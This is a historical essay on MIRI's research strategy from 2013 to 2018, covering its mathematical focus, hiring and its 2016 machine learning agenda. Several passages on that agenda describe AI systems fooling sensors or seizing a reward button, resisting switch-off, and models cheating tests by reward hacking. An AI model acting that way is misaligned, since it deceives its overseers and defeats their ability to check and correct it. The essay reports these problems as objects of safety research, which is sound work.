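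The argument for starting with the Löbian obstacle was more modest. In the post, Yudkowsky said he had used first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, because it had plenty of existing machinery for self-reference, though he called it a poor fit for most real environments. In October he valued the problem for being "crisp and mathy". When Steinhardt suggested that MIRI might be wrong about what mattered, Yudkowsky said it was "probable in the first place" that the obstacle would turn out to be irrelevant. He thought it sad but still plausible that the work would teach nobody anything about how a system can reason about itself, and much less likely that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI.

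The head of a research programme rarely says that its best-known problem is probably irrelevant, and the admission is strong evidence for the tractability explanation. Steinhardt was much more excited about another problem, how an AI could acquire a utility function it doesn't yet know. Yudkowsky said he could state other unsolved problems, but they weren't "as crisp". He also had a strategic reason for his preference, since he expected specifying the goals to be about 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the machine so that it kept to those goals as it improved itself.

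The main sceptic in the June discussion, whom others addressed as Jonah, thought precision was worth little here. He argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible designs for AI, so studying one had a negligible chance of helping. Engineers, he said, can narrow down a huge number of possible bridges by experiment, because finding that a material is too weak rules out every design that uses it. He thought people should wait until they had a better idea of what general AI would look like. The reply, again evidently from Yudkowsky, was that ideas carry over from one design to another, since otherwise sixty years of AI research could have made no progress.

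That answers the point about the number of designs better than the point about experiments. Yudkowsky's substitute for experimental feedback was mathematical proof. In another reply in the *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* discussion, he argued that it was more valuable to put a problem in a form where you can tell whether your proof goes through than to rely on verbal argument and intuition. Attempting a proof can reveal errors in your reasoning, but not whether you chose the wrong design to reason about.

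### Which academics to approach

Karnofsky thought MIRI could get more people working on the problem in two ways, by interesting mathematicians in its work or by going after academics in Steinhardt's field. Yudkowsky never directly compared the two in the edited transcript. He doubted that many academics of any kind could do the work. He said they rarely chose problems by asking which mattered most, and stopped criticising their own ideas when they did turn to Friendly AI. He was more encouraged by Fallenstein, who had spent many weeks on the problems and might be developing the necessary skill.

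Karnofsky expected the bad habits to disappear once academics took the subject seriously. Amodei thought Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all his evidence that others lacked the skill came from Friendly AI, and they were debating whether his way of studying that subject had value. Yudkowsky answered that he had no theory about why others failed and was only describing what he saw.

Steinhardt asked him not to judge newcomers by their first proposals. He said it would be just as silly to compare Yudkowsky with a machine learning researcher on their ability to implement an algorithm, "because Eliezer hasn't spent any time developing that skill". Nobody disagreed, according to the transcript MIRI published. This is direct evidence for the premise of the skills explanation, though Yudkowsky could have lacked the skill because he decided early on that he wouldn't need it.

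A later exchange is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Steinhardt said MIRI wasn't engaging with entire academic fields, each of which probably contained at least one good idea. Yudkowsky said maybe, and that he was sure there were "subfields of math" with useful concepts he hadn't found yet. His example came from mathematics, although Steinhardt had been talking about academia in general.

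Muehlhauser said he moved from strategy research to technical work at the start of 2013 because nobody else was going to begin the technical work, and because some strategic questions could only be answered by people trying to build the systems. He also wanted the able thinkers who were attracted by technical problems to think about strategy, so he was starting a reading group for workshop participants on the draft of Bostrom's book.

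Using mathematics to attract recruits in this way fits the skills explanation only if ability is specialised. Muehlhauser seems to have thought it was general, in which case it hardly mattered whether his recruits were mathematicians. Steinhardt challenged that assumption when he doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the task. If he was right, MIRI was selecting people whose talent suited the problems it already had.

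Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues and less with "whatever academics we can get to pay attention to us". This puzzled Muehlhauser, because engaging academics was a large part of his daily work. He thought he and Karnofsky might only disagree about which people in AI to talk to. Steinhardt said he would have described the distinction as one between mathematicians and others.

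Some of MIRI's distance from machine learning had a strategic reason. Muehlhauser thought the deeper disagreement was over whether to work on the problem in public, because someone could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky agreed, since so much of the work would consist of building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. This fear is a reason to be warier of machine learning researchers than of logicians, although neither man said so in the transcript. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky's team and needed a whole field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would like that plan better if he could imagine everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having learned how to build an ordinary general AI five years earlier.

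He was also discouraged that the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had tried to engage academics and failed. He said this had shaped much of his strategy. Amodei thought Foresight's technical ideas were poor, which suggests a less discouraging reason for its failure.

### The plan of June 2014

MIRI met Steinhardt again in January 2014 and published a new plan five months later. Its reasons for concentrating on mathematics in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) were largely those of the year before, but it held them with more confidence. MIRI had made progress on many fronts and saw much more to do if it had more researchers, which it took as proof that its agenda was "highly tractable". It believed it had "tested and validated" its new focus. But the test was whether the research produced results, and MIRI could have passed it even if those results had no bearing on the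 machines people would eventually build.

MIRI had also learned that newcomers found it difficult to contribute at its workshops, so it now planned to hold workshops mostly or only for "veterans" and to prepare tutorials for everyone else. In October Yudkowsky had valued the Löbian obstacle because other people could work on it, but eight months later MIRI reported that most of them needed long preparation first. The people who contributed most had read Yudkowsky's essays on the web forum Less Wrong, and MIRI planned to publish the essays as a book partly for this reason. Tractability could still have been Yudkowsky's motive, but MIRI's experience suggests that a precise statement of a problem helped outsiders less than he had hoped, and that the kind of mathematician MIRI had imagined in 2013, who could understand a problem quickly and start work, was fairly rare.

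Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, had been raising the subject at conferences, and MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could do. MIRI planned to give them the agenda it was writing. It considered advertising in a magazine for computer scientists as well as one for mathematicians, so it was not looking only for mathematicians.

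Machine learning was again missing from the plan. The omission is harder to explain than it was in 2013, because Karnofsky and Steinhardt had since told MIRI's leaders in person that they were trying to win over the wrong academics. If MIRI had a considered answer, the plan was a natural place to give it. But MIRI was also trying to raise $1.7 million that year, and a plan written with donors in mind is an unlikely place to discuss critics' best objections.

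## Whom MIRI recruited and how far it stood from machine learning researchers

In January 2013, while MIRI was still working out its new plan, it recommended 22 university courses to would-be researchers in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, by Louie Helm, who was its deputy director by the end of that year. Ten were in mathematics, nine in computer science or electrical engineering, and one each in statistics, cognitive science and economics. One of the 22 was a machine learning course, and Helm suggested deep learning as an extra topic. He thought mainstream AI had many useful techniques but no general algorithm for intelligence, so researchers would have to "go back to mathematics" and build their own methods.

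Helm gave a strategic reason about three months before MIRI published a plan that didn't mention machine learning. In the comments under his post, another member of staff, evidently Muehlhauser, wrote that MIRI wanted great mathematicians at that stage, not great programmers. The work mostly involved turning vague problems into mathematical ones and then solving them.

### From the reading list to a job offer

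About a dozen people contacted MIRI about the course list in 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious workshop applications, not counting spam and people who were "clearly incapable of math research". By the time of the review, it had processed 180 of them and thought 60 of the applicants promising. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop in 2013, and about half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

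MIRI held five workshops that year, four lasting a week and one lasting three weeks. Each opened with a day or two of tutorials, and then the participants worked on MIRI's open problems. Altogether 35 researchers took part, so 12 must have come by some route other than the application form. Fifteen had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. MIRI didn't give the fields of the other 20, or say whether any of the computer scientists worked on machine learning. Nearly all the participants were under 30, and only three held faculty posts. MIRI wanted more experienced people, who would know the existing results and be better at writing up their own.

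The last stage was a job offer. In March 2014 Muehlhauser announced, in *One Medical expansion of MIRI* (2014), that MIRI had hired two of the 35, Fallenstein and Soares. Fallenstein had attended four workshops. Soares was a software engineer at Google who had taught himself much of the material on the course list in time for the December workshop. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, as he recalled in *Upcoming AMA with New MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* (2015). MIRI didn't require recruits to have a degree in mathematics, but it did expect them to know the subject.

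The course list favoured people willing to study logic on their own, and the application form favoured people who were good at mathematics. To do well at a workshop, a newcomer had to make progress within days on a problem MIRI had already stated. To get a job, they also had to agree with MIRI about which problems were worth working on. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) acknowledges that the organization used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste. A good machine learning researcher could have passed every stage, but knowing machine learning wouldn't have helped them much at any of them.

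### The researchers MIRI hired

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. The table lists the 17 full-time researchers MIRI is known to have recruited over the next five years. MIRI described most of the later recruits in *Final fundraiser day* (2015), its *September 2016 Newsletter*, *Two new researchers join MIRI* (2017), *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, *Summer MIRI Updates* (2018) and its *December 2018 Newsletter*. Some of the information about degrees comes from MIRI's *Our Team* page and Ryan Carey's CV.

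| Researcher | Year | Training | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | 2014 | Mathematics, Vienna | Modelling human and animal behaviour |
| Nate Soares | 2014 | Not stated | Software engineer, Google |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015 | PhD in mathematics, Berkeley | Applied machine learning and data science, Quixey |
| Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Master's in computer science, Stanford, studying machine learning | None stated |
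| Andrew Critch | 2015 | PhD in mathematics, Berkeley, on algebraic geometry applied to machine learning models | Algorithmic trader, Jane Street |
| Scott Garrabrant | 2015 | PhD in mathematics, UCLA, using theoretical computer science | None stated |
| Ryan Carey | 2016 | Medicine; master's in bioinformatics | Data scientist |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | Doctoral study in computer science, Southern California | None stated |
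| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | Pure mathematics, Waterloo | Automatic construction of deep learning models, Google |
| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017 | Mathematics, Stanford | Software engineer, Google, with some machine learning |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Mathematics, Chicago; doctoral study in logic, Berkeley | None stated |
| Jesse Liptrap | 2017 | PhD in mathematics, Santa Barbara | Google's Knowledge Graph; bioinformatics |
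| Nick Tarleton | 2017 | Computer science and decision science, Carnegie Mellon | Lead architect, Quixey |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2018 | Computer science, Australian National University | Software engineer, PayPal |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | 2018 | Computer engineering, Virginia Tech | Software engineer, Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| James Payor | 2018 | Mathematics and computer science, MIT | Draftable, a software startup |
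| Edward Kmett | 2018 | Not stated | Programmer in the language Haskell, who maintained many of its libraries |

Eight of the 17 trained in mathematics, five in computer science or computer engineering, one in both subjects and one in medicine. MIRI didn't state the training of the other two. MIRI didn't describe anyone as trained mainly in theoretical computer science, although Garrabrant used it in his doctoral work. Eight of the 17 had worked in software.

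The last six in the table joined later, after MIRI began recruiting engineers. Of the first eleven, seven were mathematicians by training, but five of the eleven (LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Eisenstat and Herreshoff) had some experience of machine learning. MIRI evidently didn't avoid people who knew the subject, and by the end of 2015 it had three of them on a small team.

This weakens the claim that nobody at MIRI could have done machine learning, but it doesn't show that MIRI had experts in it. Taylor was the only one of the five who had made it a main part of her studies. The other four were mathematicians who had used it in a job or a thesis. MIRI also wrote these descriptions to impress donors, so it had a reason to mention any machine learning experience but not to say how slight it was.

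The table is probably incomplete. MIRI left Herreshoff out of its list of 2017 hires, though it had announced that he would start that April. It also calls the staff list on its team page "non-exhaustive". MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gives a net gain of three researchers since the 2017 fundraiser, while the newsletters name four new ones, so at least one person may have left. The table also omits part-time staff, interns and outside associates, as well as Mihály Bárász, a mathematician and former Google engineer who accepted a post in 2015 and then deferred it. The most serious gap is that MIRI never published the names of people it rejected for research jobs or who turned it down. If machine learning researchers were among them, it would matter a great deal whether MIRI had rejected them or they had turned it down.

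### Which came first, the problems or the mathematicians

Yudkowsky had been working on MIRI's problems for about a decade before it hired any of these people. By MIRI's account, he arrived at timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, around 2005, though he didn't write it up in much detail until 2009 and 2010. Between 2003 and 2009 he worked on self-modifying AI, partly with Herreshoff and for one summer with Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay. That work produced early versions of many of the problems MIRI described in 2013. He and Herreshoff worked on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009.

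So the staff's skills can't explain where the agenda came from. The evidence for the earlier dates is imperfect, because most of the self-modification work stayed unpublished and the dates come from MIRI's own review. But Yudkowsky's decision theory was public by 2010, four years before Fallenstein and Soares joined.

The skills explanation could still be true of Yudkowsky himself. He may have taken up decision theory because he liked it or was good at it, and the recruitment record doesn't show whether he did. He also had a talented mathematician among his early collaborators, Herreshoff, who earned two honourable mentions in the Putnam, the best-known American university mathematics contest. One version of the strategy explanation doesn't fit the dates. The success of opaque deep networks can't have motivated Yudkowsky in 2005, because it was still seven years away.

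Muehlhauser, who led the change of direction in 2013, wasn't a mathematician. In 2011 he told Michael Anissimov, in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*, that he had studied psychology at university and found that he learned better by teaching himself. He was therefore not following his training when he put mathematics first, though he may have been deferring to Yudkowsky.

Once MIRI had a mathematical programme, though, its recruitment tended to keep the programme mathematical. This began with the April 2013 workshop, where 12 people tried as many of the open problems as they could. MIRI wanted to find out quickly which problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute. Three lines of work made the most progress: Paul Christiano's on truth and probability, LaVictoire's on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, and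 Fallenstein's on the Löbian obstacle. MIRI later hired two of the three researchers.

The result of a test like this depends on the people as well as the problems. People proving theorems would have made no progress on a problem that needed experiments on learned systems, and MIRI would have concluded that the problem was less tractable. The researchers who did best on the remaining problems then became the candidates for jobs. At least nine of the first eleven hires had worked with MIRI or attended one of its research events before they joined. Hiring this way is cautious for a small organisation, but it does little to bring in new subjects.

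The written problems had the same effect. Before 2013, MIRI had published no open problem as well defined as those it published that year, so topics did enter the programme when someone found a precise way to state them, as the tractability explanation predicts. But the people who did this were increasingly those MIRI had selected for being good at logic.

In November 2014 Soares replaced Helm's course list with the *MIRI Research Guide* (2014). He dropped machine learning, along with algorithms, functional programming, numerical analysis, and parallel and quantum computing. He explained that Helm had included whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while the new guide covered only what a newcomer needed to understand MIRI's current research. He said that knowing what modern AI could do was "quite nice" but had little bearing on the open problems.

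A hobbyist who was trying to build a general AI at home objected in the comments, with an argument from an AI textbook. A program looking for a route to a goal can search forwards from the start, or it can search from both ends and meet in the middle. If there are ten options at each of six steps, searching forwards means examining up to a million routes (10⁶), while searching from both ends means examining only about 2,000 (2 × 10³). He argued by analogy that MIRI should work on the theory of safe AI and on practical designs at the same time, using each to guide the other, because otherwise it might find a theory that no buildable machine could satisfy.

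Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define "friendly" formally, and that until it could, it had no goal from which to start searching for designs. Another commenter, Kaj, sympathized but worried that practical AI research might show MIRI's whole mathematical framework to be the wrong one, and that MIRI wouldn't notice. Soares accepted that other approaches would make much more use of existing AI techniques, and said it would be nice to try several at once, but that "there are currently only three of us."

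His rule was sensible for a study guide, but it also meant that newcomers learned what the existing researchers were using and then became the next researchers. When MIRI adopted its machine learning agenda in 2016, it added a note saying that the guide didn't cover that agenda.

### Distance from machine learning

The most common complaint Muehlhauser heard in 2013 from first-rate academics MIRI had approached was that its work was not formal enough, or took more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. The first half of that complaint is a reason to become more mathematical, so part of MIRI's taste for formality was a response to outsiders and depended on which outsiders it was talking to. In the review, Muehlhauser listed fields in which researchers could treat MIRI's problems as ordinary open questions: AI safety engineering, philosophy, mathematical logic, theoretical computer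 science and economics. He added "other fields" but didn't name machine learning.

On 21 January 2014, Muehlhauser and Steinhardt discussed the difficulty of communicating with AI researchers. *Conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI Strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser 2014) summarizes the discussion in paraphrase. Muehlhauser believed the main obstacle was "inferential distance", the amount of background argument a listener hasn't yet heard. He would meet AI researchers who said that human-level AI was 300 years away but had never thought about how to estimate this and didn't want to spend time on it. Steinhardt thought that cultural and communication differences might be the bigger problem. He would simply have pointed out that people rely more and more on autonomous systems, and that badly engineered ones can fail badly.

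That pitch doesn't require belief in a self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt said he didn't believe all of MIRI's claims himself, though he thought the problem was really important. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, and he found much of Yudkowsky's writing unclear and too long. He thought it was better at winning converts than at informing sceptical readers, who were the people MIRI most needed. Muehlhauser had raised this with Yudkowsky and been surprised to learn that they had different ideas of clarity. Muehlhauser wanted readers to come away with an organised map of the argument, while Yudkowsky wanted them to feel deeply that its conclusion was true.

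Being more courteous and writing more clearly would have closed only part of the gap between MIRI and machine learning researchers. When Muehlhauser asked about drawing researchers into MIRI's own topics, Steinhardt said he didn't know how to persuade AI people that decision theory was relevant, "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant". Muehlhauser thought that program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification, might be even more likely to be useful than decision theory, though he wasn't sure. He said MIRI might tell academics that it had chosen its focus "in part due to comparative advantage". He was MIRI's director and was discussing strategy, so this is good evidence that skills played some part in the choice, though "in part" leaves room for other reasons.

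Steinhardt was a machine learning student, but he wanted people to work on turning intuitive requirements into formal ones and on more flexible ways of verifying programs, including probabilistic ones. Muehlhauser returned to an idea he had raised with Fallenstein, of a machine in which only a small core would be formally verified. The two men agreed more about the value of formal methods than the later dispute suggests.

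Muehlhauser and Steinhardt also discussed a machine learning problem that closely matched MIRI's worries. Muehlhauser observed that a system might learn concepts in a way people couldn't follow. Steinhardt agreed that better tools for interpreting such systems could help with safety, and said that researchers already did some of this but maybe not enough. If MIRI avoided machine learning because trained systems were opaque, this was a way to work on the opacity directly, suggested by someone who knew the field. Steinhardt then returned to communication, and MIRI left the idea out of the plan it published five months later. Three researchers can't follow up every good suggestion, but omitting this one is hard to reconcile with a strategy built around opacity.

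Muehlhauser was talking to another group of engineers, who write software for trains and aircraft and prove that the vehicles won't collide under certain conditions. In March 2014 he said he had been immersing himself in their work. He thought they had much better intuitions about safety than ordinary AI researchers because they knew that safety had to be built in from the start. He sought them out because of MIRI's strategic argument, and doing so took him further from machine learning.

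MIRI's online research forum was similarly distant from machine learning researchers. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, the original welcome message ruled out "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". After a reader pointed out that this might discourage people from working through informal examples first, or encourage them to add symbols for show, the moderators rewrote the message. They now welcomed groundwork for self-modifying agents, abstract properties of goal systems, theoretical or computational models of MIRI's topics, and anything else directly connected to its mission. The new wording didn't exclude machine learning, but little in it would have attracted someone whose results came from experiments.

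*Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) explains that many early users of the forum, which opened to more contributors in March 2015, came from a closed email group on decision theory or from Less Wrong. MIRI had a practical reason to rely on such people. Muehlhauser had found that researchers who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about without helping it. The people who contributed most were thinking about how an AI would use the answer. But relying more on people who already shared its outlook gave MIRI fewer chances to meet anyone who could tell it that the outlook was wrong.

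### Whether MIRI could afford machine learning researchers

MIRI may have had few machine learning researchers simply because it couldn't afford them. Technology companies were paying them very well, and MIRI was a charity that spent $1.65 million in 2015. If a leading researcher had cost $500,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, one salary would have taken about 30% of that budget.

*MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) advertised for a "math researcher" at competitive pay. Fifteen months earlier, MIRI had said that it wanted mathematicians, not programmers. This suggests that pay wasn't the main obstacle to hiring machine learning researchers. If it had been, MIRI should have looked for them and failed to get them. The summary of the conversation with Steinhardt about why AI researchers weren't joining in doesn't mention salaries.

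MIRI also hired people who could earn a lot elsewhere. Soares, Eisenstat and Herreshoff came from Google, and Critch had been a trader at Jane Street. They presumably accepted less money because they cared about the work, and a machine learning researcher who cared as much could have done the same. Pay also doesn't explain who came to the workshops, since people could attend for a week without giving up a salary.

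MIRI may still have been unable to pay enough to hire senior people. In December 2017 it told engineers, particularly those with machine learning experience, that it was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed. It could not have promised that in 2014. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and much of the increase came from donors who had made money in cryptocurrency. Its research plans also changed in 2017, so we can't tell from the offer whether MIRI would have recruited such people earlier if it had had more money.

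## MIRI's machine learning agenda of 2016 and the engineers it sought in 2018

In 2016 MIRI started a machine learning agenda with its existing researchers. The next year it began recruiting software engineers, while its leaders kept much the same view of machine learning. Because the topic changed in the first case and the staff in the second, comparing them helps to separate the effect of strategy from that of skills. If skills decided MIRI's topics, the researchers should have drifted back to mathematics, and the engineers should have moved MIRI towards the kind of system that other engineers were building. If strategy decided them, the engineers should have changed its direction very little.

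### Why MIRI turned to machine learning

MIRI (2016) announced the new programme in May, saying recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. It wanted to know what would follow if similar methods led to general AI. Jessica Taylor, who led the work, later dated the idea to about March 2016, when she came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning systems. Around the same time, some of her colleagues began to expect general AI sooner. MIRI also hoped the agenda would encourage machine learning researchers to work on safety.

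In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said the agenda assumed that future AI would resemble a more powerful version of present machine learning, that it would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building systems to carry out limited tasks, such as curing cancer, would be a good idea. She wasn't confident that all of this was true, but thought it plausible enough to deserve serious attention.

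MIRI was responding to new evidence about deep learning, as the strategy explanation predicts. But the skills explanation also predicts a turn toward machine learning, because Taylor, who had studied it more than any other MIRI researcher, had joined only the year before.

In 2016, MIRI changed its subject more than its methods. In August, MIRI (2016) described the goal as developing formal models and theoretical tools for AI systems like those of the day. Answering readers' questions for MIRI (2016) in October, Taylor said the ideal researcher could take a difficult philosophical problem and find parts of it to formalise mathematically. MIRI would follow the AI field at a high level and otherwise concentrate on theoretical work relevant to its interests. It also still considered foundational work important. When it published the full agenda in July, it repeated that making AI safe would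 be much harder without a formal theory of reliable reasoning.

### The eight problems

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems. Six of them can be put briefly:

- *Robust human imitation:* getting a system to do a difficult task as a person would do it.
- *Informed oversight:* getting a system that writes a story, for example, to report on it as well, so that a person can spot plagiarism.
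- *Conservative concepts:* getting a system that has seen 100 burritos to make more of them without making tiny ones that only technically count.
- *Impact measures:* getting a system to build a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials.
- *Mild optimization:* getting a system to stop once it has done the task well enough.
- *Averting instrumental incentives:* removing a system's motives to gather resources or prevent people from switching it off.

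The remaining two were inductive ambiguity identification and generalizable environmental goals. The first aims to have a system recognise when its training data don't settle a question. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with an old parable about the American army, which trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system, shown an American tank in sunshine, would detect that this combination was missing from its training data and refer the question to a person.

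An existing method called KWIK learning ("knows what it knows") does this in simple cases:

1. The system starts with a set of hypotheses, such as "Soviet tanks have this shape" and "Soviet tanks are in bright pictures".
2. It checks what each remaining hypothesis predicts about a new picture.
3. If they all agree, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it says it doesn't know, and a person supplies the label.
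4. It discards every hypothesis that the label contradicts.

Suppose one of ten hypotheses is correct and the labels are reliable. The system never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when the correct hypothesis agrees. Each question eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so the system asks at most nine questions.

Unfortunately, efficient versions of the method exist only for small or very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis isn't in the set. The real world is too complicated for anyone to be sure that it is. Taylor therefore tried a weaker assumption. Let Q(f) be the probability that the system gives to a rule f for labelling pictures, and P(f) the probability that it ought to give. She assumed that, for some number k and every rule f,

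*Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.*

If k is 10, the system can be badly wrong, but it never gives a rule less than a tenth of its probability under P. Taylor wanted the system to do almost as well as if it had known P from the start. Her early results suggested this was possible in some settings without catastrophic mistakes.

Generalizable environmental goals are goals about the world itself rather than about what a system's sensors report. If you wanted a robot to put a sandwich in a room, you could train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a reward button when they see food. But an object that weighs the same as a sandwich and looks like one to the camera and the person would earn the same reward. The training data fit "put a sandwich in the room" and "fool the camera, the scale and the person" equally well, and a capable enough robot might find the second easier, or might take the button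 and press it itself.

Adding more sensors makes the deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues didn't expect more sensors to be enough against a very capable system. They wanted a system that would rate fooling every sensor as a failure even if it knew how to do it. It was hard even to say what a theorem about this would have to prove, whereas work on ambiguity identification could start from existing theorems.

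### What came of the agenda

In May MIRI said Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year. By August it had added Carey and an outside associate, Stuart Armstrong, to the group. MIRI (2016) reported a machine learning workshop on environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimization.

The machine learning agenda mainly concerned value specification (how to state a system's goals correctly) and error tolerance (how to keep the system safe if those goals are slightly wrong). Soares scored MIRI's progress every year from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he had predicted a 3 for both value specification and error tolerance in 2016, but gave them a 2 and a 1 respectively. He gave a 5 to logical uncertainty and the related work on world-models together, and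 a 4 to Vingean reflection, for which he had predicted a 1.

One man gave these scores to his own institute, and MIRI noted that the agenda didn't fit the categories neatly. Error tolerance had scored 1 in 2015, before the agenda existed. MIRI had moved half its team to a subject on which it was already doing badly, while its mathematical work was going unusually well.

In its review of 2017, MIRI said it had reduced its focus on the agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other work. The researchers on it had moved on to other projects, on good terms. An outside reviewer had thought the turn towards machine learning was a mistake, but found in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) that most of what MIRI published was still agent foundations work that few other people would have produced.

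### Taylor's account

The best evidence about what went wrong is Taylor's *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), which she said gave her own view and not MIRI's official position. She said progress had been slow. Her work on ambiguity identification, some of it with Carey, seemed to her in retrospect to be a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident. She and others understood many of the problems slightly better, but still too vaguely to make concrete progress.

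Taylor thought the main cause was that the problems were very hard. She had mostly chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, not because she had a strong sense of how to make progress. The argument for a problem was usually that an existing approach had a flaw that people seemed to avoid. The agent foundations problems, by contrast, had started from a strong intuition that a solution ought to exist. The new agenda also covered more of the safety problem at once. Its researchers assumed that powerful learning systems were available and studied how to use them safely, so they had to face hard questions about goals that could be put off under the older agenda.

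If the problems would have defeated anyone, MIRI's skills don't explain the failure. But Taylor judged their difficulty by how MIRI's researchers had fared, and the intuition that a problem should have a solution probably comes partly from experience with similar problems. MIRI had far more experience in logic than in machine learning.

Her second reason supports the skills explanation more directly. She strongly preferred theory to experiment, called this a personal bias, and didn't know whether she would want safety researchers in general to share it. The problems had turned out "not to be very amenable to purely-theoretical investigation". A group with different habits might have started running experiments at that point. Taylor had the training to do so, which means critics are wrong about her when they say that MIRI's researchers did mathematics because it was all they knew. Her account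 does support the claim that they did it because they liked it.

Taylor thought the problems were hard to study theoretically because they lacked "a clear mathematical aesthetic for determining what counts as a solution". Someone working on logical uncertainty can write down conditions that good reasoning should meet and then prove that an algorithm meets them. She wasn't sure that the problem of environmental goals had a recognisable mathematical statement. This fits the tractability explanation best, because MIRI took up a subject for strategic reasons, couldn't make it precise, and went back to subjects it could make precise.

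Taylor also admitted that she had mostly done other things while officially leading the project. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction, MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. In November and December she thought about why Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. She then worked on whether an idealised learning method could be trusted, and after that on strategy and how groups form beliefs. She thought she had mostly been right to do so, because she expected the other work to achieve more, but she regretted that it had made "the official story somewhat misleading".

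Taylor's decision to leave the project was strategic in that she expected more from other work, but she also said that the other topics kept feeling better to think about, which is closer to taste. Because the agenda's leader spent so little time on it, we can't learn much from it about what MIRI could have achieved in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy's doubt about MIRI's advantage in such work was never properly tested.

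One of MIRI's hopes for the agenda had been closer ties with machine learning researchers. But Taylor, who led it, afterwards put less weight on making research understandable to outsiders, which she had once counted in the agenda's favour. She thought that people who didn't work on AI safety were worse at telling good research from bad, and that trying to satisfy them would encourage worse research.

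### Researchers trained in machine learning

A month after MIRI announced its programme, a group made up largely of machine learning researchers published a similar list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five practical problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted;
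- overseeing a system when human feedback is expensive;
- letting a system explore safely;
- keeping a system reliable when it meets data unlike its training data.

MIRI matched all of these except safe exploration to problems in its own agenda. Reward hacking, for instance, corresponded roughly to environmental goals.

Two of the six authors, Amodei (by then at Google Brain) and Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy in 2013. A third, Christiano, had done work that stood out at MIRI's first workshop that year. MIRI credited Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas for its agenda and thanked Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah for useful discussions. So in 2016 MIRI was getting advice on machine learning from people who knew the subject well.

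The two groups chose their problems differently. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that people could study in existing systems. Taylor and colleagues focused less on building on existing research and more on new directions. They also wanted much stronger guarantees, for example that after some period a system would make no significant mistakes.

Neither reward hacking nor oversight has been solved as of 2026. Leading AI models still sometimes cheat by finding a way to pass a test without doing the task. But researchers can count how often a model cheats, change the training and count again without a mathematical definition of cheating. Oversight has progressed further. Researchers learned to train one model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its predictions to reward another model. By 2025 this was a standard way of training chatbots. It reduces the number of human ratings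 needed, but it doesn't solve the problem of rating work that people can't judge.

Taylor was right that the problems were hard, since a much larger field hasn't solved them either. They were also easier to study by experiment than by theory, as she suspected, and people who liked experiments found plenty to work on.

Still, the comparison is loose. Amodei and colleagues had selected problems for their links to existing research, so it isn't surprising that existing methods helped. The people who continued this work had years of better models to experiment on, and some worked at large companies with far more money and computing power than MIRI. They also accepted partial improvements that wouldn't have satisfied MIRI. Their progress doesn't show that MIRI would have done as well by hiring a few machine learning researchers in 2016, or that it would have considered their results a success.

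### An alternative to gradient descent

By the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff thought that general AI might come sooner than they had expected, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any great new idea. MIRI concluded that its research should give more weight to AI that resembled existing machine learning. It advertised for software engineers to build and test safety ideas "related to machine learning". In December it still particularly wanted engineers with machine learning experience and planned to hire about ten research staff, mostly engineers, within two years (MIRI 2017).

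However, one of the main themes of the new research MIRI described in 2018 was a search for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each of a network's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

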